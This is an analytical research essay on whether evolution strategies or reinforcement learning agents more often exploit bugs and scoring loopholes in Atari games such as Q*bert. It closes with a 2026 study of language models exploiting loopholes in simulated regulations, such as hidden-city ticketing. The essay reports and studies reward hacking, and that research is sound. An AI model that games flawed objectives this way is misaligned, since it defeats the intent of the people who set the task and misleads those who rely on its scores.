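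None of these scores suggests an exploit. A2C's 15,759 points are worth a little over four pyramids, and a human tester scored 13,455.

The DQN score is less reliable as a baseline. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) lists DQN at 13,117 points, almost three times as many. The difference probably comes mostly from the starting positions, since the test games in that paper began with idle steps, and starting from human positions is generally harder. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) compares published results under both rules. With human starting positions instead of idle steps, DQN's median score across the games falls from 79% of the human level to 68%, and that of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, falls from 223% to 153%.

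The starting rule could matter even more for the blinking-pyramid bug, which requires a particular route over the first pyramid. An evaluation that begins partway through a human's game may already be past the start of that route. An agent could therefore trigger the bug reliably from the normal start and still have an unremarkable average score from human starting positions.

### The record of 24,000

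Lehman and colleagues write that the Freiburg exploit raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. They do not name the earlier record holder, but it was probably C51, a reinforcement learning agent from 2017 that averaged 23,784. Two other agents of the time, ACKTR and Reactor, averaged about 23,000, so 24,000 was a reasonable figure for the record in mid-2017.

In October 2017, four months before the Freiburg preprint, Dabney and colleagues reported Q*bert scores of 23,784 for C51 and 572,510 for their own new agent.

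The claim also compares the score of one successful game, "nearly a million", with reinforcement learning scores averaged over many games. The new agent averaged 572,510, so it must have scored at least that much in some game. Its best game may have passed a million, but the paper does not list individual games. The best Freiburg policy averaged 263,242, less than half the existing record.

### Agents with six-figure averages

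#### QR-DQN

Dabney and colleagues' agent, QR-DQN (quantile regression DQN), predicts 200 numbers for each action, where DQN predicts one. Together these numbers describe how the future reward might vary, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average. The group tested two versions that differ only in how training penalizes small prediction errors. QR-DQN-0 penalizes them in proportion to their size, while QR-DQN-1 squares errors smaller than 1.

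On Q\*bert, QR-DQN-0 averaged 26,646 points and QR-DQN-1 averaged 572,510. Both trained on 200 million frames with the same network, so training budget doesn't explain the difference. The change in the penalty may have helped, but the difference could also be luck. The group's test curves show only one training run per algorithm, and Q\*bert scores can vary enormously between runs with identical settings, as they did in Freiburg.

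The scoring rule also favours high results. After every million frames of training, the group tested the agent for 500,000 frames, and they reported the best test average. The figure of 572,510 is therefore the highest of about 200 averages. If a policy earns huge scores in only some of its games, this rule will tend to pick a test that happened to include more of those games than usual. The Freiburg group instead played 30 games with the final policy from each run.

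#### IMPALA

In February 2018, the same month as the Freiburg group, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) published *IMPALA*, which reports an average of 351,200 points on Q\*bert. In their system, many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to a central learner. The copies always act on a slightly outdated policy, and the learner corrects for this. The score is averaged over 200 games, each beginning with 1 to 30 idle steps, so it is a more reliable estimate than QR-DQN's.

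In IMPALA's results, an agent with a small network averaged 18,901 points on Q\*bert after 200 million frames, while one with 15 convolutional layers, the kind that process images, averaged 351,200 after the same number. The larger network needs more computation per frame, so it used more computation in total for the same amount of play. A third agent, which learned all 57 Atari games with a single network, averaged 10,717 on Q\*bert.

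The group had chosen the training settings by tuning A3C on six games, including Q\*bert. This may have raised IMPALA's scores on the game, but it cannot explain the gap between the two networks, because both used the same settings.

#### Ape-X

Horgan and colleagues' agent, Ape-X, used much more computation. For each game, 360 copies played for five days and produced 22.8 billion frames, or about 12 years of continuous play. Training used a graphics card and 376 processor cores. The cores ran for a total of about 45,000 core-hours, eleven times the 4,000 processor-hours of a Freiburg training run. Leaderboards list Ape-X's Q\*bert score as 302,391 points.

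Each copy of Ape-X takes random actions at its own fixed rate, from 40% of the time down to less than 0.1%. All the copies store their experience in a shared memory, and the learner more often samples experience that the network predicted badly. If one copy ran into an endless bonus, the network would at first predict those rewards badly, so the learner would sample them more often. Ape-X therefore has a way to keep a rare discovery, whereas canonical ES discards every variant at the end of a round.

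Horgan and colleagues also trained the agent on six games for 35 hours with between 8 and 256 copies. Scores rose steadily with the number of copies, although the learner made the same number of updates each time. More copies might have helped by keeping the memory fresher, so the group ran 32 copies and stored each experience eight times, which replaced old experience as quickly as 256 copies would. The scores did not match those from 256 copies. Horgan and colleagues conclude that the benefit came largely from better exploration and less overfitting to limited experience.

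That is better evidence that a larger search budget leads to new discoveries than the Freiburg experiment, which never varied the number of processors. But it comes from reinforcement learning, and the group measured scores without counting exploits.

#### The scores together

| Agent | Frames per game | Average on Q\*bert |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 200 million | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 200 million | 26,646 |
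| QR-DQN-1 | 200 million | 572,510 |
| IMPALA, small network | 200 million | 18,901 |
| IMPALA, large network | 200 million | 351,200 |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 302,391 |

Ape-X trained on 114 times as many frames as QR-DQN-1 and scored about half as much. Leaderboards also list two later DeepMind agents, R2D2 at 408,850 and Agent57 at 580,328. Agent57's score is only about 1% higher than QR-DQN's 2017 score.

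The tables published by Salimans, Dabney, Espeholt and their colleagues give Q\*bert scores for twelve reinforcement learning agents, two of which reached six figures. In the main Freiburg comparison, one in six evolution strategies training runs did. The matching proportions are a coincidence, because a published score doesn't necessarily represent a single training run and may be the best of several. Still, these numbers are no evidence that very high scores were rarer under reinforcement learning.

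### Ordinary play, the Coily trick or the blinking pyramid

A high score alone does not prove that an agent exploited anything. Dabney and colleagues do not describe how their agent played Q\*bert, so the best available test is to calculate what each explanation of its score would require.

Ordinary play could in principle produce such a score. Completing a later pyramid, where every cube needs two landings, earns 1,050 points for the colour changes and a bonus of 3,100, or 4,150 in total. At that rate, a player would need about 138 pyramids to reach 572,510 points. The game would award 34 extra lives along the way, so the player could lose a life every four or five pyramids and keep going.

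The QR-DQN paper does not state how long a test game could last, so it is unclear whether the agent would have had enough time. Half an hour was a common limit, and it is hard to believe the agent could have played fast enough under it. It would have had to finish a pyramid every 13 seconds and land on more than three cubes a second, even before allowing time for the bonus countdown. Without a limit, a single game could have filled the whole test of 500,000 frames, or about two hours and 19 minutes, and one pyramid a minute would have been enough.

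Whether luring Coily off the edge could explain the score also depends on the time limit. At 500 points each time, the agent would have to do it 1,145 times. In half an hour, that is once every 1.6 seconds, which is as implausible as it was for the Freiburg score. Over the longer period, it is once every seven seconds, which might be possible.

The blinking pyramid bug is consistent with the average score of 572,510 in either case. At about 600 points a second, it would produce that many points in 16 minutes. The average could also come from a mix in which 58% of games had the bug and scored 980,000 points, while the others scored 20,000.

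| Explanation for 572,510 points | Half-hour limit | One game of 500,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | a pyramid every 13 seconds | a pyramid a minute |
| Luring Coily off the edge | a snake every 1.6 seconds | a snake every 7 seconds |
| Blinking pyramid | 16 minutes of endless bonus | 16 minutes of endless bonus |

With a half-hour limit, the blinking pyramid would be much the most likely explanation, but without one the score fits all three.

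IMPALA's lower average is harder to interpret. To reach it in half an hour, an agent playing normally would have to complete about 85 pyramids, or one every 21 seconds. That requires two landings a second, which is demanding but less obviously out of reach. If the average instead came from a mix of games with and without the bug, the bug would have to occur in about 69 of the 200 test games, on the same assumptions about good and bad games as before.

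The 200 separate scores would probably settle the question. If an agent occasionally got an endless bonus, its scores would fall into two distant groups, as in the Freiburg results, while ordinary play would more likely give a continuous spread. But the tables for QR-DQN and IMPALA give only averages, without standard deviations.

A sudden jump in score can come from learning a basic skill, such as surfacing for air in Seaquest, so the size of the jump from 26,646 to 572,510 doesn't prove an exploit either. In Dabney and colleagues' table, C51 scores 266,434 on Seaquest, while the other agents score between 932 and 8,268.

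One piece of circumstantial evidence suggests that reinforcement learning researchers had already met a bug in Q\*bert. Ziyu Wang, the source of Machado and colleagues' warning about the game, was the first author of the paper that introduced the network design used in Ape-X. Wang could easily have learned of the bug by watching a reinforcement learning agent, but Machado and colleagues do not say so, and their warning may concern a different bug.

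There is therefore no good evidence for the third premise, that reinforcement learning did not find the bug. Reinforcement learning agents had scores that the bug would explain well, and at least one of those scores predates the Freiburg result. It is unknown whether the agents used the bug, but watching a video of QR-DQN or IMPALA playing Q*bert could answer the question in a few minutes.

### Exploits in other Atari games

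There is less doubt that reinforcement learning exploited Tennis. Random play loses by 23.8 points on average, and the human tester lost by 8.3. An agent that combined two improvements to DQN, prioritized replay and a dueling network, scored exactly 0.0. An agent that won and lost equally often would rarely average exactly zero, so this one had almost certainly found a way to stop points from being scored, most likely by never serving. It had trained on 200 million frames with a single graphics card. C51 and QR-DQN-1 trained on the same number of frames, but they learned to play properly and won by more than 23 points.

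Road Runner is a better-documented case. The player is a bird that collects seed along a road while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a reinforcement learning agent that learned, without demonstrations, to let itself be killed near the end of the first level. It could then collect points there again instead of moving on to the harder second level. The Freiburg group first thought they had found this kind of scoring loophole in Q\*bert.

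This was apparently not an isolated case. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) remark that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through a score exploit that looks very different from human play. The published scores are consistent with this, since the human tester averaged 7,845 points, DQN 39,544 and QR-DQN-1 64,262. However, the scores do not show how many of the agents' points came from the exploit. Hester and colleagues' agent learned partly from recordings of people playing, but their remark is about agents in general.

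In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and needs keys to open its doors. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used reinforcement learning and one recorded human game to train an agent. The agent began near the end of the recording and started from earlier points as it improved. It scored 74,500 points, more than the person in the recording. While playing, it made a key reappear, which the researchers attributed to a flaw in the emulator.

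| Game | Behaviour | Method | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | probably never serving | DQN with prioritized replay and a dueling network | no |
| Road Runner | dying to repeat the first level | reinforcement learning | no |
| Montezuma's Revenge | making a key reappear | reinforcement learning from points along a recorded game | yes, one |

The demonstration probably made the Montezuma's Revenge exploit much easier to reach. Without demonstrations, DQN, C51, QR-DQN-1 and IMPALA all scored zero in that game, and an agent that never picks up a key cannot discover that keys can reappear. A demonstration takes the agent to distant parts of the game that it might never find by random exploration, so this case is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning finds on its own.

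The Tennis and Road Runner cases are stronger evidence on that point, but both are loopholes in the scoring, and the game programs appear to work as written. They show that reinforcement learning agents exploited Atari games in these years with ordinary budgets, but not that the agents were equally good at finding programming errors that need precise timing, such as the one behind the blinking pyramid.

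### What can count as a baseline

"Reinforcement learning" covered such a wide range of budgets in 2017 and 2018 that a comparison with evolutionary search can come out either way. Horgan and colleagues list the resources that several agents used for each game:

| Agent | Frames | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 1 graphics card | 9.5 days |
| C51 | 200 million | 1 graphics card | 10 days |
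| Rainbow | 200 million | 1 graphics card | 10 days |
| UNREAL | 250 million | 16 cores | not given |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 376 cores, 1 graphics card | 5 days |

OpenAI ES trained on more frames than DQN but less than a twentieth as many as Ape-X, so whether evolutionary search appears to have had the larger budget depends on which of the two is the baseline. OpenAI ES finished training in about an hour, and the small version of IMPALA completed its 200 million frames in less time than that.

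Few groups had the resources to run the largest agents. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) includes a distributed version of Rainbow built on the Ape-X design, but the researchers lacked the time and computing resources to test it on all the games. The experiments in the main paper used a single copy of the agent. Many published baselines therefore come from small experiments, and their scores are a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could find with hundreds of processors.

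A fair reinforcement learning baseline for Q\*bert would match the evolutionary search in at least one stated resource, such as frames or processor-hours. It would also use the same starting positions, time limit and number of training runs, and report scores for individual games. No published comparison on Q\*bert does all of this. The A2C comparison comes closest in its test conditions, but A2C trained on about a third as many frames as OpenAI ES. The Freiburg group trained no reinforcement learning agents of its own.

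Higher scores since then have not shown whether evolution strategies exploited Atari games more than reinforcement learning did. In 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. Researchers still used Atari games in 2026, including to compare evolution strategies with DQN, but a new record on Q\*bert would not answer the question unless someone also reported how the agent earned its points.

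## Differences between the methods other than compute

Even if evolution strategies exploited Q*bert more than reinforcement learning did, computing power may not be the reason. The two methods also differed in what they maximized, how they explored new behaviour, which policies they favoured and the rules they played under. Any of these differences could make an exploit easier to find, keep during training or repeat in a finished policy. Nobody has varied them one at a time on Q*bert, so the evidence comes from how the algorithms work and from experiments on other games.

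### The objective

#### Clipped and raw rewards

Luring Coily off the pyramid in Q*bert earns as many points as 20 colour changes, but after reward clipping it counts the same as one. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when every reward is larger than 1, clipping makes an agent maximize how often it scores, however small the gains.

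*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared a variant of DQN trained on clipped rewards with one that used Pop-Art, a method that leaves rewards unclipped and rescales the network's predictions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent chased ghosts and scored higher. In another game, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The Freiburg policy for Space Invaders, which trained on raw points, hit the mothership every time. However, scores in some games got worse with raw rewards.

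Clipping would affect the two Q*bert exploits differently. It removes most of the reason to learn the Coily trick, because each snake takes several seconds and, after clipping, earns no more than a single cube. The blinking pyramid gives about 600 points a second, or 40 per step. If some of those points arrive at every step, the clipped reward is 15 a second, the highest rate possible. Hopping over the pyramid at two landings a second earns a clipped reward of about 2 a second. An agent trained on clipped rewards would still have a strong reason to keep the pyramid blinking once it had learned how.

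Reinforcement learning agents with clipped rewards got caught in similar loops. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes a Bank Heist agent that learned that bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out and never reached a good score. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

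Reinforcement learning also does not require reward clipping. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained A3C on raw rewards by compressing its estimates of future reward with a function close to a square root. An estimate of 25 points becomes about 4 and one of 500 about 21, so the larger estimate still counts for more.

#### Discounted and whole-game scores

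With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward $k$ steps away counts for $0.99^k$ of its value, so discounting modestly reduces the value of a reward a few seconds away but removes almost all the value of one a minute away.

| Payoff | Delay | Value in a whole-game score | Value at discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 50 steps (3 seconds) | 100 | 60.5 |
| 100 points | 1,000 steps (67 seconds) | 100 | 0.004 |
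| 1,000,000 points | 1,000 steps (67 seconds) | 1,000,000 | 43 |

An agent with this discount factor values 100 points three seconds away more than a million points 67 seconds away. An evolution strategy adds up the rewards from the whole game, so it counts the million points in full. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list this sensitivity to distant rewards among the advantages of evolution strategies over methods that discount.

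Discounting should therefore make exploits with a distant payoff harder to find and keep. The blinking pyramid does not fit this description very well, because the points start as soon as the policy completes the first pyramid and then keep coming. With a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted value of an endless stream is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

If the first pyramid takes ten seconds, or 150 steps, the stream is still worth about 22 at the start of the game and nearly the full 100 when the agent has to make the right move. Discounting would mainly hide how long the bonus lasts, not the bonus itself, since the first 20 seconds of the stream contain 95% of its discounted value.

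Researchers discount future rewards because learning is often harder without discounting. Hessel and colleagues tested different discount factors on an artificial task, a chain of nine positions with a large reward at one end. Their agent did best with factors between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse with higher ones. An undiscounted reinforcement learning agent might therefore value the Q*bert bug more but be worse at learning how to reach it.

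#### Training across lost lives

Ending a training episode when the player loses a life amounts to setting the discount factor to zero at that moment. DQN then learns the value of an action that loses a life from the immediate reward alone, without counting any points earned with the next life.

This blocks exploits that require dying, such as the one in Road Runner.

The rule's effect on the Coily trick depends on which of the two Freiburg explanations is right. If the agent loses a life with each jump, as described in the preprint, the rule would remove the incentive to repeat the trick. If the game fails to take the life away, as described in the conference version, the training episode continues and the rule makes no difference.

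For the blinking pyramid, the rule matters only if the lives the policy wasted helped to trigger the bug, and players disagreed about whether they did. Even if wasting lives helped, a policy that reached its last life by playing badly could still find the bug by chance and learn the final moves. Training across lives may have made the Freiburg result more likely, but the evidence is weak.

### Noise in parameters and noise in actions

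DQN's random actions are independent of one another, and each lasts a single step. An evolution strategy adds noise to the network's weights once, before the game begins, and the altered network plays the whole game.

Such and colleagues suggest two ways this could help a search. A variant takes the same action each time it meets the same situation, which makes it easier to tell whether the action is good. A single change can also affect many situations in the same way, for example by making the policy move up more often everywhere.

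Random actions are especially disruptive in a game like Q*bert, where one wrong hop can cost a life. If an exploit depends on 20 decisions in a row, an agent that acts randomly one time in ten will get through them without a random action in about 12% of attempts ($0.9^{20}$). With 100 decisions, that falls to about one attempt in 38,000. An evolved variant that has the right sequence can repeat it without random actions interrupting it.

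Holding the noise fixed makes a precise exploit easier to repeat but may not make it easier to find. Each game tests only one variant, while an agent that takes random actions tries hundreds of small deviations per game and can learn from each. Reinforcement learning can also use very little noise. In Ape-X, the large distributed agent, the copies with the least noise took random actions less than 0.1% of the time. Such a copy would complete the 100 decisions without a random action in about nine attempts out of ten.

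There is some evidence that the two kinds of noise lead to different behaviour. When Salimans and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots with evolution strategies, some learned to walk sideways or backwards. The group never saw such gaits with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds noise to actions. These gaits are not exploits, though, and the paper does not report how often each one appeared.

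### How the length of a game affects the estimates

Salimans and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why evolution strategies might do better in long games than policy-gradient methods, which include A3C.

In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method plays one game of $T$ steps, observes the score $R$ and estimates the gradient as

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p(a_t; \theta).$$

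Each term in the sum is the direction to change the parameters $\theta$ that makes the action taken at step $t$ more probable. A high score makes every action taken in the game more probable, including those that didn't contribute to it. If the score depends only weakly on any single action, the terms behave like $T$ independent noise terms whose variances add, so the variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to $T$.

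The estimate from one variant in an evolution strategy is

$$R\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the parameters and $\sigma$ its size. The algorithm draws this noise once per game, so the expression has no sum over steps and its variance does not grow with their number.

By this argument, a policy-gradient estimate from a game of 25,000 steps has about 25 times the variance of one from a game of 1,000 steps, so it would take 25 times as many games to reach the same precision. An exploit like the blinking pyramid, which prolongs a game for as long as the rules allow, would therefore make learning noisier under policy gradients. The extra length would not add this noise under an evolution strategy.

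A small experiment by Salimans and colleagues is consistent with the argument. They trained Pong policies that chose a new action every one, two, three or four frames. Training took around 100 updates in each case, even though a policy that chooses every frame makes four times as many decisions per game as one that chooses every fourth frame.

The argument assumes that both methods explore about equally and that the policy-gradient method uses the simple estimate above. In practice, policy-gradient methods such as A3C discount rewards and use estimates of future reward. Both techniques reduce the effective number of steps, though they can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. The argument also does not apply to DQN or QR-DQN, which learn action values and never compute this sum. QR-DQN had the highest Q*bert average of the period, so noisy policy gradients cannot be a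 general reason for reinforcement learning to miss the bug.

### Selection for robust networks

Most of the differences so far make exploits more likely under evolution strategies. But the way these algorithms choose between networks should make them less likely to favour exploits that fail after a slight change to the network.

OpenAI ES maximizes the average score of a cloud of networks around the current one. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effects of this with artificial two-parameter landscapes in which height represents the score. In one, a path rises steadily but gets narrower. A search with a wide cloud stops partway, because further along most of the cloud would fall off the sides. A search with a narrower cloud gets further, and finite differences, a method that measures the slope at a single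 point with tiny steps, follows the path to the end. In another landscape, a ring surrounds a hole. The wide cloud settles with its centre in the hole, where the score is lowest, because most of its members are then on the ring.

The evolution strategy also favored robust networks in the humanoid walking task. Researchers took ten networks of similar skill from each of OpenAI ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, and made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each network. When the alterations were the same size as those used to train the evolution strategy, its networks kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods.

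A bug that requires precise timing resembles the narrow path. If only a few of the networks in the cloud can trigger it, moving towards it may lower the cloud's average reward, and an evolution strategy should move away from it. But a wide cloud can also help. In a third landscape, a stretch with no reward separated the search from a better region. The wide cloud crossed it because some of its members were already on the other side, while a narrower cloud and plain finite differences got stuck. Selection for robustness could therefore help the search find a bug, while making it less likely to keep a fragile way of using it.

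*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes the distinction between the two methods. It proves that their estimates differ only by random noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the number of variants. But the proof assumes that both methods use steps of the same size. The humanoid result concerns large steps, which measure the average slope over a wide area, and the proof does not show that this average equals the slope at a single point.

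#### The fragile policy from Freiburg

The policy that found the blinking pyramid failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes. This is unexpected for a method that favours robust networks, but it has at least three possible explanations.

Robustness to changes in the network is different from robustness to changes in the game. The Freiburg policy failed when the starting delay changed, with its parameters unchanged. Lehman, Chen and colleagues left open whether one kind of robustness leads to the other. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noted that even their best policies for some games were not robust to noise in the environment.

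An exploit that often fails can also raise the average score if it earns very many points when it works, as it did for the Freiburg policy. Maximizing the average therefore doesn't discourage such an exploit.

Finally, canonical ES moves towards the best 50 of its 798 variants instead of maximizing the average score of the whole cloud. It ignores how badly the other variants do, so a trick that fails in most of the cloud can still guide the search. The humanoid experiment used OpenAI ES, which gives weight to every variant, so its result may not apply to canonical ES.

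Repeating the robustness test on the Freiburg policy would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could make 1,000 altered copies of its network and count how many still trigger the bug from each starting delay.

### The rules of the game

#### Caps on the length of an episode

The fixed Freiburg cap of 25,000 steps left plenty of time for an endless bonus to accumulate. Salimans and colleagues used an adjustable cap, set for example at twice the average game length, which could have cut the bonus off much sooner.

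Suppose that a share $p$ of the variants triggers the endless bonus and plays until the cap $c$, while the others last $L$ steps. The cap settles where it equals twice the average length:

$$c = 2\left(pc + (1-p)L\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{2(1-p)L}{1-2p}.$$

If ordinary games last 500 steps and 8 of every 30 variants trigger the bug, the cap settles at about 1,570 steps, or less than two minutes of play. With a bonus that starts after 200 steps and pays 40 points per step, each of those variants would earn about 55,000 points, compared with nearly a million under the Freiburg cap. If half or more of the variants use the bug, the cap keeps rising.

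Both algorithms use only the ranks of the scores, and 55,000 points would still put a variant at the top, so the lower score would make little difference to selection. The search would still keep the exploit unless an adjustable cap ended the game before the bonus had earned many points, so the cap would mostly make the discovery look less spectacular.

Reported scores also depend heavily on the time limit used in testing. Machado and colleagues stopped games after five minutes, while many reinforcement learning papers used a 30-minute limit. A five-minute limit would limit the score from the blinking pyramid to about 170,000 points. Such and colleagues capped their genetic algorithm's training games at 20,000 frames, slightly more than five minutes.

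#### Deterministic games and sticky actions

Play is deterministic after the idle steps, so a search can keep a sequence of actions that works only with exact timing. Machado and colleagues write that starting from positions in recorded human games has the same weakness.

Sticky actions, a remedy for memorized play, give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action. A change of direction then takes effect on time in 75% of cases and at least one frame late in the rest. A memorized sequence with ten changes stays exactly on time in about 6% of games, and one with 20 changes in about 0.3%.

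Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to replacing some of the player's actions with random ones, partly because in games such as Q\*bert a random hop can send the player off the edge. With sticky actions, a policy that responds to the screen can avoid such falls by releasing the joystick before the character lands. The Brute only replays memorized actions, so it can't do this, and it lost most of its points.

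Evolved networks can also depend on determinism. Machado and colleagues describe an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone with HyperNEAT, an older evolutionary method. Networks evolved in deterministic games did significantly worse once the games contained a little randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in deterministic games but handled disturbances better.

Sticky actions would probably have made the Freiburg policy even less reliable, since changing the starting delay was already enough to make it fail. But they would not necessarily prevent policies from exploiting the bug. People have triggered it by hand without frame-perfect timing, so a policy trained with sticky actions might learn a more reliable version of the same moves.

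Most reinforcement learning agents of the time played the same deterministic games, so determinism alone does not explain a difference between the methods. But those agents' own random actions disturbed their play during training, whereas the Freiburg variants played without any disturbance after the starting delay. The evolution strategy could therefore more easily keep a routine that depends on exact timing.

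#### Later rules for testing

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* proposed a stricter standard, SABER, in 2019. It requires sticky actions in training and testing and all 18 joystick actions, and agents get no information about lost lives. Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training games at fixed points, so they cannot pick the best policy of a run. Games have no time limit in practice, but they end after five minutes without reward.

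Sticky actions make the blinking pyramid harder to reach by a memorized route, but without a time limit, a policy that did reach it could go on scoring indefinitely. The five-minute rule would never apply because the policy would keep earning points. SABER marks such cases as "infinite gameplay" and counts them as twice the human record when it averages across games.

The human record for Q*bert, set without a time limit, is 2,400,000 points. On a scale from random play (0%) to that record (100%), the best Freiburg policy averages about 11%. A successful game reaches about 41%, although its score is far higher than those of other programs.

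The same paper retested Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, with sticky actions, no life information and all 18 joystick actions. Rainbow's median score across games fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the way to the human record. The three rules changed together, so the result does not show how much each one affected the score.

### The rival causes compared

| Feature of the Freiburg training | Likely effect on exploits | Evidence |
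|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | Coily trick easier to keep; little effect on the blinking pyramid | Moderate: experiments on other games |
| Whole-game scores | Exploits with distant payoffs easier to find and keep; smaller effect on the blinking pyramid | Moderate: clear arithmetic, no test on Q*bert |
| Training across lives | Exploits that require dying easier to keep | Weak for Q*bert: unclear whether its bugs require it |
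| Noise in parameters | Precise sequences easier to repeat; effect on finding them unclear | Weak: unusual gaits in simulated robots |
| Estimates unaffected by game length | Long-running exploits easier to keep than with policy gradients | Moderate: a mathematical argument and a test on Pong; does not apply to DQN |
| Selection for robust networks | Fragile exploits harder to keep | Good for OpenAI ES on the humanoid task; doubtful for canonical ES |
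| Fixed cap of 25,000 steps | Much higher scores from endless exploits; little effect on selection | Moderate: arithmetic based on the observed scoring rate |
| Deterministic play after the start | Memorized sequences easier to keep and repeat | Strong in other games; most reinforcement learning agents had the same advantage |

Most of these features would have helped the Freiburg search keep or repeat an exploit, and all of them were present at once. A higher rate of exploits in the Freiburg search would therefore not be evidence that computing power made the difference, unless a reinforcement learning agent had trained under the same conditions. Computing power may still have mattered, since some of these features could have made a large amount of it more useful.

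### Which method had the larger budget

Another difficulty with the claim about computing power is that the methods rank differently depending on the unit. The table gives network computation in forward passes and counts each backward pass as two, consistent with Salimans and colleagues' estimate that avoiding backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation.

| Method | Frames | Machine time | Network computation, in forward passes |
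|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | about 230 graphics-card hours | 1.25 billion |
| A3C, one day | 320 million | about 380 core-hours | 0.24 billion |
| OpenAI ES, one hour | 1 billion | 720 processor-hours | 0.25 billion |
| Canonical ES, "5 hours" | roughly 5 billion | 4,000 processor-hours | roughly 1.25 billion |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | about 45,000 core-hours and 120 graphics-card hours | at least 5.7 billion |

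The Freiburg group did not publish its total number of frames, so the estimate assumes that a full run played five times as many frames as OpenAI's one-hour run. The figure for Ape-X counts only the passes needed to choose actions and leaves out its training.

OpenAI ES trained on more frames than DQN but used only a fifth as much network computation. It used nearly twice as much processor time as A3C. Its processor time cannot be compared directly with DQN's, because a graphics card does far more of this work in an hour than one processor core does.

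The Freiburg run that found the bug used about 25 times as many frames as DQN but roughly the same amount of network computation. Frames are probably the more relevant unit for finding a bug, since a policy can trigger it only while playing. The Freiburg search used many more frames than most reinforcement learning agents of its time, including QR-DQN and IMPALA, which used 200 million each, but less than a quarter as many as Ape-X.

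## Direct comparisons of evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on flawed objectives

Nobody seems to have given evolutionary search and reinforcement learning the same flawed objective and number of attempts on an Atari game, then counted how often each exploited the flaw. The closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, use language models.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in which a language model tries to score points under a set of rules. The 32 historical settings reconstruct real regulations as they stood before anyone closed their known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes planted by the researchers, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model cannot rely on what it knows about real institutions.

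One historical setting rewards an air traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. Reinforcement learning produced a plan that included "hidden city" ticketing, buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover. The plan also included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags travel on to the final stop. It matched nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list for that setting.

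In each attempt, the model receives the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates the score. The first model does not have access to the list. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and later plans that break the new rule earn nothing.

The reinforcement learning method was a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same prompt and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. It ran for ten rounds of six plans each. The evolutionary method, adapted from the prompt-search algorithm EvoPrompt, did not change the parameters. It maintained a population of plans, picked two parents, favoring those with high scores, had the language model combine and alter them, and kept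 the best plans. A third method sampled 60 plans from the unchanged model.

All three methods had 60 attempts per setting, but they used different amounts of computation. Reinforcement learning also had to update the model, and the evolutionary search had to make extra calls to the model to combine and alter plans.

To measure loophole use, Liu and colleagues started from a list of the amendments that would close each setting's loopholes. A language model then judged whether a plan exploited the weakness that an amendment addressed. It agreed with the final human label on 93 of 100 test pairs, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83.

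The table gives the percentage of listed loopholes that at least one plan exploited. The last column weights each group by its number of settings.

| Method | Historical | Planted | Planted, invented worlds | All 72 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| 60 plans from the unchanged model | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |

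In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the rates for evolutionary search and reinforcement learning differ by about one percentage point over all 72 settings. The paper emphasizes the historical settings, where reinforcement learning led by eight points. The two were level on the planted loopholes, and evolutionary search led by seven points in the invented worlds. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates.

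In the historical settings, the two methods began almost equal. The first successful plan from reinforcement learning covered 44.4% of the listed loopholes, and the first from evolutionary search covered 43.4%. Reinforcement learning took the lead only as the search continued and new rules closed the earlier loopholes. Nobody repairs Q\*bert during training, so the first success is the better comparison with Atari.

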